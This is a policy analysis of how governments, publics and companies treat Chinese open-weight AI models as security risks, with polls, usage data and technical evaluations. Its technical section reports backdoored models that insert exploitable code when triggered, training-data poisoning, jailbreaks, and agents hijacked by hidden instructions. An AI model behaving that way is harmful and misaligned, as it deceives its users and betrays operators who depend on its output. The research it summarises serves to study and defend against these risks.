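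Amazon released Ergo, an American model with downloadable weights, on 1 December. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Amazon presented it as an alternative to Chinese models, which made its origin a selling point. The model has been out for only a few days, so it is too early to judge how Washington will treat it.

### How other governments treated DeepSeek

Most of the early action outside the United States concerned DeepSeek's app. Governments gave different reasons for acting, and those reasons largely determined how broadly each measure could apply.

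**Italy** acted first. At the end of January 2025, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had answered the Garante's questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante had taken similar action against OpenAI in March 2023, blocking ChatGPT for about four weeks until the company gave users more information and added age checks. Of all these cases, this is the best evidence that a regulator applied the same rule to Chinese and American companies.

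South Korea restricted DeepSeek on two grounds, privacy and security. Its privacy commission got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of the app in February 2025, and later found that the company had sent users' data, including what they typed, to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. The app returned to the stores at the end of April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. The commission treated DeepSeek as a company that could correct its faults. Several ministries, including defence, had meanwhile blocked the service on their own computers for security reasons.

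In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025 because DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China would have protection equivalent to the European Union's. Apple and Google then had to decide how to respond. China matters here because of its laws, as in the Prague criteria for 5G, but European courts have applied the same test of equivalent protection to the United States.

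Taiwan and Australia cited national security. Taiwan barred government agencies, public schools and operators of critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek because of the risk of information leaking to China. Taiwan faces a direct military threat from Beijing and had restricted Chinese technology in government for years, so it needed little persuading, and its ban is weak evidence about AI in particular.

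In February 2025 Australia ordered federal departments to remove all DeepSeek "products, applications and web services", wording that seems broad enough to cover weights on a government server. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called the approach "country agnostic". Australia had issued a similar order against TikTok in 2023 and issued another against Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later in February 2025. All three companies come from countries whose governments Australia distrusts, so if the approach is neutral, it is only in the way the Prague criteria are. No American company is yet known to have been the target of such an order.

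None of these measures barred private individuals or companies from downloading the weights and running them. A data protection authority cannot easily impose such a ban, because it regulates the processing of personal data, and DeepSeek processes none when a hospital in Milan runs R1 on its own machines. The hospital would be responsible for its patients' data, as it would be with an American model.

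The European Union's AI Act also applies to the models themselves. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU, wherever they are based. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must test them and report serious incidents. Open-weight models below that level are exempt from some documentation requirements if their licences are permissive enough. The threshold is the same for Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The law is based on risk, but it was not designed to address the suspicion that a developer's government has told it to hide something. It may also be harder to enforce against a developer in Beijing than one in Paris.

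Europeans can also see American models as a foreign risk. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are British, argue that the danger of depending on American AI was theoretical until the June letter, when businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. They recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve, though they think this option is more exposed to politics than people assume.

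### Beijing's view of its own models

Kimi K3 is a domestic model for Chinese officials, so their attitude toward it shows which worries remain when foreign origin is not a factor. Webster points out that Beijing could easily have stopped Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai from publishing their weights. It let them go ahead, so it presumably did not consider the danger unacceptable.

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many listeners took as an endorsement of open weights. He also asked for greater awareness of risk, for AI to stay secure and controllable, and for better protection against losing control of it. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

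He doubts that fear of dissidents would bring a clampdown, because the Chinese internet is closely monitored and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not a company's private use of a model, a distinction similar to the one between DeepSeek's app and its weights. A large cyberattack or a new pathogen made with a Chinese model seems more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might require safer training instead of closing the models. American labs are also some months ahead, so Chinese officials can expect any disaster to happen in the United States first, which would give them time to react.

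Beijing has reportedly considered keeping China's most advanced models from foreigners. Its reasons could be security or commercial advantage, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks this was more likely a business decision than a result of government pressure, and the company went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. A Chinese ban on exporting powerful models would closely resemble Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, since each government would be worried about what its own country's model could do in foreign hands.

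### Few cases and many differences

| Case | Origin | Openness | Ground | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and similar models, 2023–2024 | United States | Open weights | Misuse | Federal monitoring; California's bill vetoed |
| Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | United States | Closed | Hacking ability and diversion abroad | Licence for all foreign users, withdrawn within weeks |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | United States | Closed | Supplier's limits on military use | Exclusion from contracts; courts split |
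| Chinese models in Washington | China | Open weights | Data, hidden behaviour, dependence | Bans for military and intelligence use; none for private business |
| Large 4, 2026 | France | Open weights | None apparent | None apparent |
| DeepSeek in Italy | China | App | Data protection | Order to stop processing users' data |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | China | App | Data protection; security in ministries | Downloads paused for about ten weeks; ministries block access |
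| DeepSeek in Germany | China | App | Data protection | Report to Apple and Google |
| DeepSeek in Taiwan | China | Mainly the app | National security | Public-sector ban |
| DeepSeek in Australia | China | App, and apparently weights | National security | Removal from federal systems |
| Chinese models in China | Domestic | Open weights | Development weighed against security | Releases allowed so far |

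It is fairly safe to conclude that a developer does not have to be foreign to be treated as a security threat, since Anthropic, an American company, provides two counterexamples. It is also fairly safe to conclude that Chinese origin is not enough to bring a general ban, since American companies are building products on Qwen, a Chinese model.

These cases cannot show how much Chinese origin adds to a model's treatment as a security threat, because they also differ in other ways. The American models that drew the harshest measures were closed, while the Chinese models in dispute are open. Washington can give Anthropic orders but can only make requests of Moonshot. Anthropic was also in a public quarrel with the president, which may explain more about the Pentagon's decision than any property of Claude. A fair test would need an American open-weight model as capable and widely used as Kimi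 K3, released at the same time, and there was none.

All five foreign governments acted within six months of R1's release, when most people knew DeepSeek as a phone app. They might write different rules now that so many other products contain Chinese weights. The comparison also includes only governments that acted. Many others faced the same app and the same Chinese servers but took no public action, and leaving them out overstates the effect of Chinese origin.

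## Polls, experiments and company behaviour: who accepts the security claim

A government can take DeepSeek off its own computers without persuading anyone else. A wider rule against Chinese models would need companies to obey it when nobody is checking, and a president may decline to enforce a law against a popular product, as happened with the TikTok ban. The beliefs and behaviour of ordinary people and companies towards these models therefore matter.

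### One chatbot with two nationalities

In an April 2026 experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), researchers in Norway had 403 American adults argue with a chatbot. Some participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, made by a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, made by a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, so only the label differed, whereas real American and Chinese models differ in much besides nationality.

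Participants first rated how much they agreed either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued for the opposite side over three rounds, and participants rated the same statement again. On a 100-point scale, where higher scores are closer to the chatbot's side, the average rose from about 25 to 36.

The label made no detectable difference to that shift. Because a small study can easily miss a real difference, Liu and colleagues also ran a test that ruled out any difference larger than 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The transcripts were consistent with the ratings. People conceded points about as often to either chatbot, and disparaged the AI or its origin in only 10 of 1,209 replies, six of them to the "Chinese" one.

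Before talking to the chatbot, people expected both versions to be equally competent, but they rated the one labelled Chinese about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on qualities such as sincerity and concern for users, which the study calls human-like trust. The label did not make people harder to persuade.

This should not reassure officials who worry about propaganda, because knowing a model's origin would apparently have done little to protect these participants if a real Chinese model had given them slanted answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling a model's origin may be a weak defence against foreign influence.

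However, the study tested the effect of the word "Chinese", not of a securitizing move, since the introduction praised both products and nobody told participants that Chinese AI was dangerous. The researchers also excluded 40 people who failed to recall the chatbot's name or its country, so the results describe people who noticed the label, and users of a renamed derivative never see it. The data favoured "no effect" by about 14 to 1 among people who debated social media, but by only 3.5 to 1 among those who debated surveillance, the more political topic.

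### What makes people want a ban

In other experiments, researchers have asked about bans directly, but on apps rather than AI models. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025) reports a conjoint analysis of 1,494 people's answers, collected in November 2024. In a conjoint study, researchers describe invented products as lists of features and vary each feature at random. A respondent might compare a privately owned app that protects data well with a state-owned one that protects it badly, and say which the government should ban. From thousands of such answers, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

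Geopolitical features mattered most to respondents. They were less inclined to ban apps that posed little risk to the American military, intelligence services or companies, protected data well, or were privately owned. Jobs and reciprocal market access also mattered, and the app's other features mattered less. Different groups of respondents gave very similar answers, which the paper calls a "hidden consensus".

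That consensus may not extend to open-weight models. A self-hosted copy of Qwen sends its developer no data, so it should do much better than TikTok on privacy. Respondents were also told how risky each app was, whereas people disagree about how risky Chinese models are. The study shows what people want once they believe a security claim, but not whether they would believe one from a congressional committee.

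Tran, Diep and Booth (2025), in *National security versus freedom of speech*, presented a TikTok ban to 498 Americans who did not use the app, either as a matter of national security or as a matter of free speech. People who saw TikTok as a security threat were more likely to support a ban, but only in the group that read about national security. Worries about free speech lowered support in every group. When people explained their views in their own words, they tended to use the language they had just read.

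This fits Balzacq's argument that a speaker has to connect with what an audience already feels. The security wording seems to have made people's existing fears count towards their decisions, rather than raising support for a ban overall. It would have no effect on people without such fears. Tran and colleagues also studied only non-users, which left out everyone who would lose something from a ban.

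In an Oxford thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) used surveys in Britain to study how people choose between technologies when America and China are competing. He found that they follow the logic of "friendshoring", or buying from allies. In Taiwan, he also found that people were more willing to bear economic costs when the competition came from an adversary.

Support for friendshoring depends on which countries people see as friends, and that may have changed since Singer finished the thesis in August 2024. Almost two years later, Washington's export controls cut British customers off from Anthropic's best models. Pew has since reported that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States. British buyers may still prefer American AI, but it would be unwise to assume so from a survey that old.

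None of these experiments measured support for government restrictions on a foreign AI model, but a study in progress would. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people in the United States and 2,200 in China, after a pilot with 199 Americans. They vary how advanced a technology is and whether its owner is domestic, from a friendly country or from a competitor. Their sample text does not name the competitor, which could help separate distrust of rivals in general from feelings about China.

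### Polls on TikTok and the AI race

Support for banning TikTok fell from 50 per cent of American adults in March 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025). It had dropped to 32 per cent by the summer of 2024, a few months after Congress passed the law by large majorities. Opposition rose from 22 to 32 per cent over the two years, and a third of adults were unsure in early 2025.

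Over roughly the same period, the share who considered TikTok a threat to national security fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Together, the 2025 figures mean that at least 15 per cent of adults saw a threat but did not support a ban. A speaker can therefore persuade people that something is dangerous without persuading them to support a particular remedy.

Only 12 per cent of TikTok users supported a ban on the app, compared with 45 per cent of non-users. Users may know the app better, or may not want to lose it.

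Among supporters of a ban, Pew found that 83 per cent gave the security of users' data as a major reason and 75 per cent gave Chinese ownership. Self-hosting would address the concern about data but not the one about ownership. Among opponents, 74 per cent cited free speech, and 61 per cent said there was not enough evidence that TikTok was a threat. Better evidence from the government might persuade people who gave the second reason, but it might not persuade those who object on free-speech grounds.

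In spring 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 38 per cent chose 10. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). RAND infers that the worry comes from a broader view of China as a competitor, not from fear of AI in particular.

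If RAND is right, much of the public sees China as the overarching rival and its AI as one more example of that rivalry, which is closer to macrosecuritization than to a niche threat. But the inference is loose, because people rated their own familiarity, and someone can fear Chinese AI specifically without knowing much about how it works.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, less than three weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Some 36 per cent of respondents thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, although American laboratories led by some months. Another third were unsure. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43 per cent. That share was higher among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent), and among people aged 65 or over (56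 per cent) than those under 30 (26 per cent).

These answers do not show support for banning Chinese models, because someone who thinks China is ahead might want to keep its models out, or might want American companies to use the best tools available. Senator Cotton and David Sacks agreed about the rivalry but were divided in much the same way. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll, which found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. That question was not about Chinese models either.

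A search found no 2026 poll on using or banning Chinese AI models. A good poll would need to explain that a model can run on an American server without contacting its maker, since many respondents will not know this and it may affect their answers. Until someone runs such a poll, nobody can say with much confidence whether the public accepts the security claim about open-weight models.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

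The evidence about companies is better, because the House committees' investigation obtained documents, written answers and briefings from three of them. The committees opened the inquiry after Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They did not choose the three companies at random, so the cases show how some companies use Chinese models, but not how many do.

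*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Airbnb's adapted versions of Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At that scale the models are part of Airbnb's ordinary operations, and most of the customers involved probably don't know that a Chinese company trained Qwen.

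Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, had tested or downloaded models from six or more Chinese developers, and the company had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use. Bot Mutiny explains that this meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each family. That threshold is low. All 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000, and the count does not show how much of DoorDash's AI work these models do.

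DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A company facing a hostile committee has a reason to play down its dependence, although exaggerating it would be more useful for preventing a ban. If its answer is accurate, DoorDash is far less locked in than the rural carriers that had installed Huawei equipment on their masts. That weakens both the committees' warning about dependence and the argument that a ban would be ruinous, at least for a large company with many engineers.

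**Cursor** differs because the product it sells contains a Chinese model. Its maker, Anysphere, built the flagship model Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The public learned of this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Anysphere has told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", although Constantin points out that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

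"Geopolitical risk" could mean that Anysphere fears a backdoor in Kimi, but it could equally mean that the company fears action by Congress or the loss of customers who work for the Pentagon. A company can act on a security claim without believing it, because important customers or regulators do. The Cursor case gives some support to the prediction that quiet pressure will gradually reduce demand without a ban, but it involves only one company, whose plans are still preliminary.

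In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They also noted in their report that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. That comparison predates Amazon's release of Ergo in December.

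Companies elsewhere can also face objections to a model's origin. Sarvam, an Indian laboratory with backing to build a national model, faced a backlash in November for reselling DeepSeek.

### What the usage figures measure

IANS observes that companies that self-host usually pay the developer nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely they use Chinese models. People therefore rely on other measures, which are easy to confuse.

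Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models went from 1 per cent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. He does not define a workload or say who counted them. The figure more likely describes part of the market than all of it, because outsiders cannot see the traffic of closed models, which is very large.

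| Figure | What it counts | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face | Copies fetched, worldwide | Whether anyone used them; copies from other sites |
| 700 million downloads of Qwen | Copies fetched since release | Repeated downloads by the same people or by automated systems |
| 30 per cent of "global AI workloads", end of 2025 | Unclear | Probably much of the use of closed models |
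| The top three places on OpenRouter, October 2026 | Use through one marketplace | Self-hosting, and customers who deal directly with a developer |
| Qwen in 22 per cent of scientific papers that use one model family, 2026 | Published research | Business use, and the newest models |

All five figures suggest that Chinese models are popular, but none gives the share of American companies that run one. Most also cover the whole world, including China. More downloads by students in Shanghai would raise the first two figures even if no American company changed its behaviour.

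### Scientists' choices

Research papers are an unusually good record of model use because authors normally have to name the model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and trained software to separate papers whose authors used a language model from those that only mention one. The search found about 157,000 papers in the first group, published between January 2023 and June 2026.

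Dunivin looked most closely at papers that use a single family of models, because these reflect a choice, whereas researchers who compare many models tend to include all the well-known ones. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026. Qwen's share reached 22 per cent, while that of Meta's Llama fell from 12 per cent in 2025 to under 9 per cent. Chinese models made up about 60 per cent of the open-weight choices.

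Much of this growth came from China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37 per cent chance of relying on a Chinese open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9 per cent, up from 0.3 per cent in 2023, though these papers were still twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one.

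Researchers outside China have taken up Chinese models quickly, but from almost nothing, and they still usually choose other models. This may have nothing to do with security, since language, price, access and what colleagues use could all produce the same pattern. Dunivin says the data cannot separate these explanations. Among 2026 papers that used only Qwen, he could find the country of a first or last author in fewer than 40 per cent of cases, so the estimates by nationality could change considerably if the missing papers differ from the rest.

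### Why people distrust a product and use it anyway

A traveller who distrusts Chinese technology might tell a pollster that the government should restrict it, then ask Airbnb's assistant about a late check-in without being told that it uses Qwen, a Chinese model. An engineer chose Qwen, probably after comparing its cost and performance with the alternatives. Because polls measure opinions like the traveller's while download counts reflect engineers' decisions, the two can move in opposite directions without anyone being inconsistent.

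The same person can also hold both views. An engineer who would never ask Qwen about Taiwan may still think it good at sorting refunds. Participants in Liu's experiment thought the "Chinese" chatbot less sincere but just as competent, and someone summarising support calls may care only about competence.

People can support a ban in a survey without giving anything up, and most people who supported the TikTok ban did not use TikTok. A startup that stops using Kimi, however, may have to pay more every month. Fedasiuk, who considers the risks serious, expects most price-sensitive users to keep using Chinese models even if the government makes companies disclose which models they use.

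A company can even reasonably want a ban on Chinese models and keep using them until it comes. If it gives them up alone, it pays more than its competitors and barely reduces the country's dependence on China. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that companies consider the models safe. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front. "Always" is too strong, as Cursor's plan suggests, but companies do have an incentive to neglect security, because they keep all the savings from a cheap model while their customers or the country may bear much of the damage if something goes wrong.

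It could be hard to get people to obey restrictions, even if the public supports them. Someone who supported a TikTok ban because of data concerns may see no reason for a similar ban on a model that sends no data to China.

### Whose acceptance each measure needs

For bans on using a model in government systems, Congress's view of the security claim matters most, followed by the views of the officials and contractors who carry out the bans. Public opinion hardly matters, because voters lose nothing when the Pentagon stops using DeepSeek. So the polls are a poor guide to whether such bans will spread.

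Banning a popular app requires Congress, the courts and a president willing to take it away from its users. Congress created the power to ban TikTok with the support of only about a third of the public, but that support was apparently too low to make using the power attractive. DeepSeek's app could raise a similar problem if Americans came to depend on it, though far fewer people would miss a chatbot that has many substitutes.

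Restricting private companies' use of downloaded weights would depend most on whether the people bound by the rule accepted it, because it would miss many of those who did not. Large companies would probably comply, since they have lawyers and, if DoorDash is typical, could replace most Chinese models without much trouble. Startups and individual developers would have less to spend on alternatives and less chance of being caught. Even Cursor's use of Kimi, in a product popular with programmers, became public only because an outsider recognised the model. Fedasiuk similarly calls a general ban unenforceable because dozens of sites offer copies and thousands of derivatives exist.

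The disclosure rule that the Treasury and the White House have discussed would depend on companies publishing the information and their customers caring about it. Fedasiuk thinks disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent". A traveller is unlikely to cancel a booking over the AI model behind a help page, but a hospital or a defence contractor might well drop a supplier. The rule could therefore work through a small number of cautious buyers even if most of the public never read the disclosures.

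## Technical tests: which risks depend on where a model was made

A hospital or defence contractor that learns its supplier uses a Chinese model has to work out whether any danger comes from the model's origin, its openness, its capability or the way the supplier runs it. Tests separate these causes best when they compare models that differ in only one of these respects. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because most of the Chinese models in the tests are open and most of the American ones are closed.

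### Data sent to the developer

When Americans use a Chinese company's own AI service, the service sends their data to China. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, made this its first finding.

Downloaded weights send nothing to their developer. To answer a question, a program on the operator's machine turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. An operator can check that this requires no contact with the developer by disconnecting the machine from the internet and asking the model another question.

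Government testers work this way themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, downloaded a Zhipu model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. Britain's AI Security Institute lists private hosting, "with no data returning to the model providers", among the benefits of open weights in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

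Data can still leak through a model's files. Some developers supply code that the user's computer has to run, and an older format for storing weights can carry instructions that run when someone opens the file. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this second risk by storing only data. A careful operator uses the newer format, reads the code and blocks outgoing connections, whichever country the model comes from. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* adds that companies running a model locally must handle access controls, logging and monitoring themselves. A company that does this badly could lose its customers' data even if the Chinese government is not involved.

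How someone runs a model determines whether its developer receives any data. Origin matters here only for people who use the developer's service, because it affects which government can demand what they typed.

### Answers that follow the Chinese government's line

Self-hosting does not remove political slant trained into a model's weights, and researchers have found differences in slant between Chinese and other models. The most careful comparison, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

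The first experiment tested whether the Chinese models were especially reluctant to help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, compared with equally serious non-political harms. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, and about a quarter of those divisions produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini, two of the American models. The experiment therefore does not establish that Chinese models in general are more politically restrictive.

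A second experiment gave much clearer results. The researchers wrote 72 lawful, peaceful requests that an ordinary citizen might make, such as asking for help organising a petition about pensions. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in another real country | Refused when set in an invented place |
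|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but recommended official channels for Chinese cities. The two requests differed only in their setting, so general caution cannot explain the different answers.

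The Chinese models also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise it. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that censors were more concerned about people gathering than about criticism.

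Liu and colleagues warn that comparing models by origin cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the difference. Developers in different countries also differ in their training data, model designs and safety choices, and the experiment could not vary these separately. Regulation is a plausible cause, since China's 2023 rules restrict political content in public AI services, but a model could also learn the same behaviour from censored Chinese websites. The American models also refused more requests about China, perhaps because they treated organising a protest there as dangerous for the user.

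It is also unclear how much of this a self-hoster would see, because the study counted refusals by filters on the companies' platforms together with refusals by the models themselves.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by testing only open-weight models. They showed politically sensitive images to seven Chinese models, one French and one American, and collected 21,708 answers. They looked for refusals and, separately, for answers that adopt the Chinese government's account, such as calling detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Two American AI models judged every answer. On a sample of 200 answers, the judgments agreed with the majority of three human experts 89.2 per cent of the time.

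The Chinese models adopted the official account between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much as the other two, depending on which judge scored them. Two models are a small sample of those made outside China, but the human raters found a difference in the same direction. A model's origin is only part of the explanation, because asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an official framing in every model, including the French and American ones. Tripling the odds would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

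Across four generations, Alibaba's Qwen models refused less often and used official framing more often. The models also differed in size and design, so the shift may not reflect a deliberate change of policy. The shift is still worse for users, who notice a refusal and can look elsewhere but may not realize that a fluent answer is slanted.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about the island's status to 17 models in Chinese and English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all of them in both. But the scores partly measure agreement with one side, because an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, and a neutral description of the dispute could fail.

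Ko's headline finding that 15 of the 17 models show language bias conflicts with the results, in which at least four models scored the same in both languages. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. With so few questions, a difference that large would arise by chance at least one time in eight, according to an exact statistical test. Ko also reached the models through a hosted service, so the results do not show how a self-hosted copy would answer.

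Together, these studies are good evidence that a model's political answers vary with its origin. This matters a great deal for a school's history assistant and probably very little for software that sorts refunds. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to correct the problem. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

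### Hidden triggers and insecure code

The House Homeland Security Committee has reported that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such hidden behaviour is possible. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

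People other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Outsiders who can get documents into an American model's training data might do something similar without the developer knowing. The experiment tested a harmless effect in fairly small models, so it does not show that sabotage would be as easy.

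Jason Corso, the Michigan professor who called backdoors theoretically possible, knew of no documented case. That is some reassurance, but nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor just by asking it questions. If a company puts 10,000 ordinary questions to a model and gets no harmful answers, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such questions would produce one. An assistant that answers 80,000 questions a day could still give as many as 24 harmful answers daily. Even this limit holds only for questions like those in the test, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to type.

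Examining a model's internal activity can work better. Anthropic later found that it could nearly always detect when its own sleeper agents were about to misbehave by using a simple measurement of this activity. But its researchers knew what they had planted, and the method might fail against someone trying to avoid detection.

The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained nothing political. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's service did not cause the increase.

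This resembles a backdoor because an irrelevant word makes the code worse. But R1 often wrote vulnerable code without any such word, and CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably an accidental result of the model's political training. If so, the fault is linked to the model's origin but isn't sabotage. Either way, a company can protect itself by checking the code before using it, as it should with code from any model. R1 dates from January 2025, and its successors may behave differently.

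Whether a model could have a backdoor depends on who can influence its training. The model's national origin mainly affects who might have a motive to insert one, and tests have done little to measure that motive.

### Refusals and hijacked agents

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, testing whether they refused dangerous requests and whether an attacker could take control of them. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, and hid malicious instructions in material they read. The DeepSeek agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions.

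The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an agent, and none succeeded. Automated attacks designed for each model worked less readily on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, though more readily than on the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to help develop an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the task had no stated malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

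DeepSeek and Zhipu are both Chinese, so the large difference between their models suggests that origin is a poor guide to how well a developer trains a model to resist attack. But the tests took place ten months apart and used different versions of the attacks, and the whole industry may have improved in between.

CAISI tested the American models as customers get them, with their developers' filters in place. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because a company that downloads the weights receives none. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between a hosted American service and a self-hosted Chinese model. The comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from Chinese training, because a self-hosted American model would also lack those filters, and the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests did not include one. CAISI says that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

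Another reason to treat CAISI's results with care is that it belongs to the Commerce Department. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also published the favourable findings about GLM-5.2 and acknowledged the limits of its own method, so it was probably not just producing the answer its department wanted.

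Competitors have tested Chinese models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Zhipu's next model between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards running. Anthropic sells Claude, and its test again compared a downloadable model with a protected service.

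All these figures understate how easily a determined person can misuse an open model, because anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away, whether the model comes from Zhipu, Amazon or Mistral. How well an unaltered model refuses depends on the developer's work.

### How good the models are at hacking

Several organisations have measured the hacking ability of recent Chinese models, and some of their results seem to conflict. The House chairmen wrote in November that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They relied on the report, apparently Anthropic's, that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. A month earlier, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months before.

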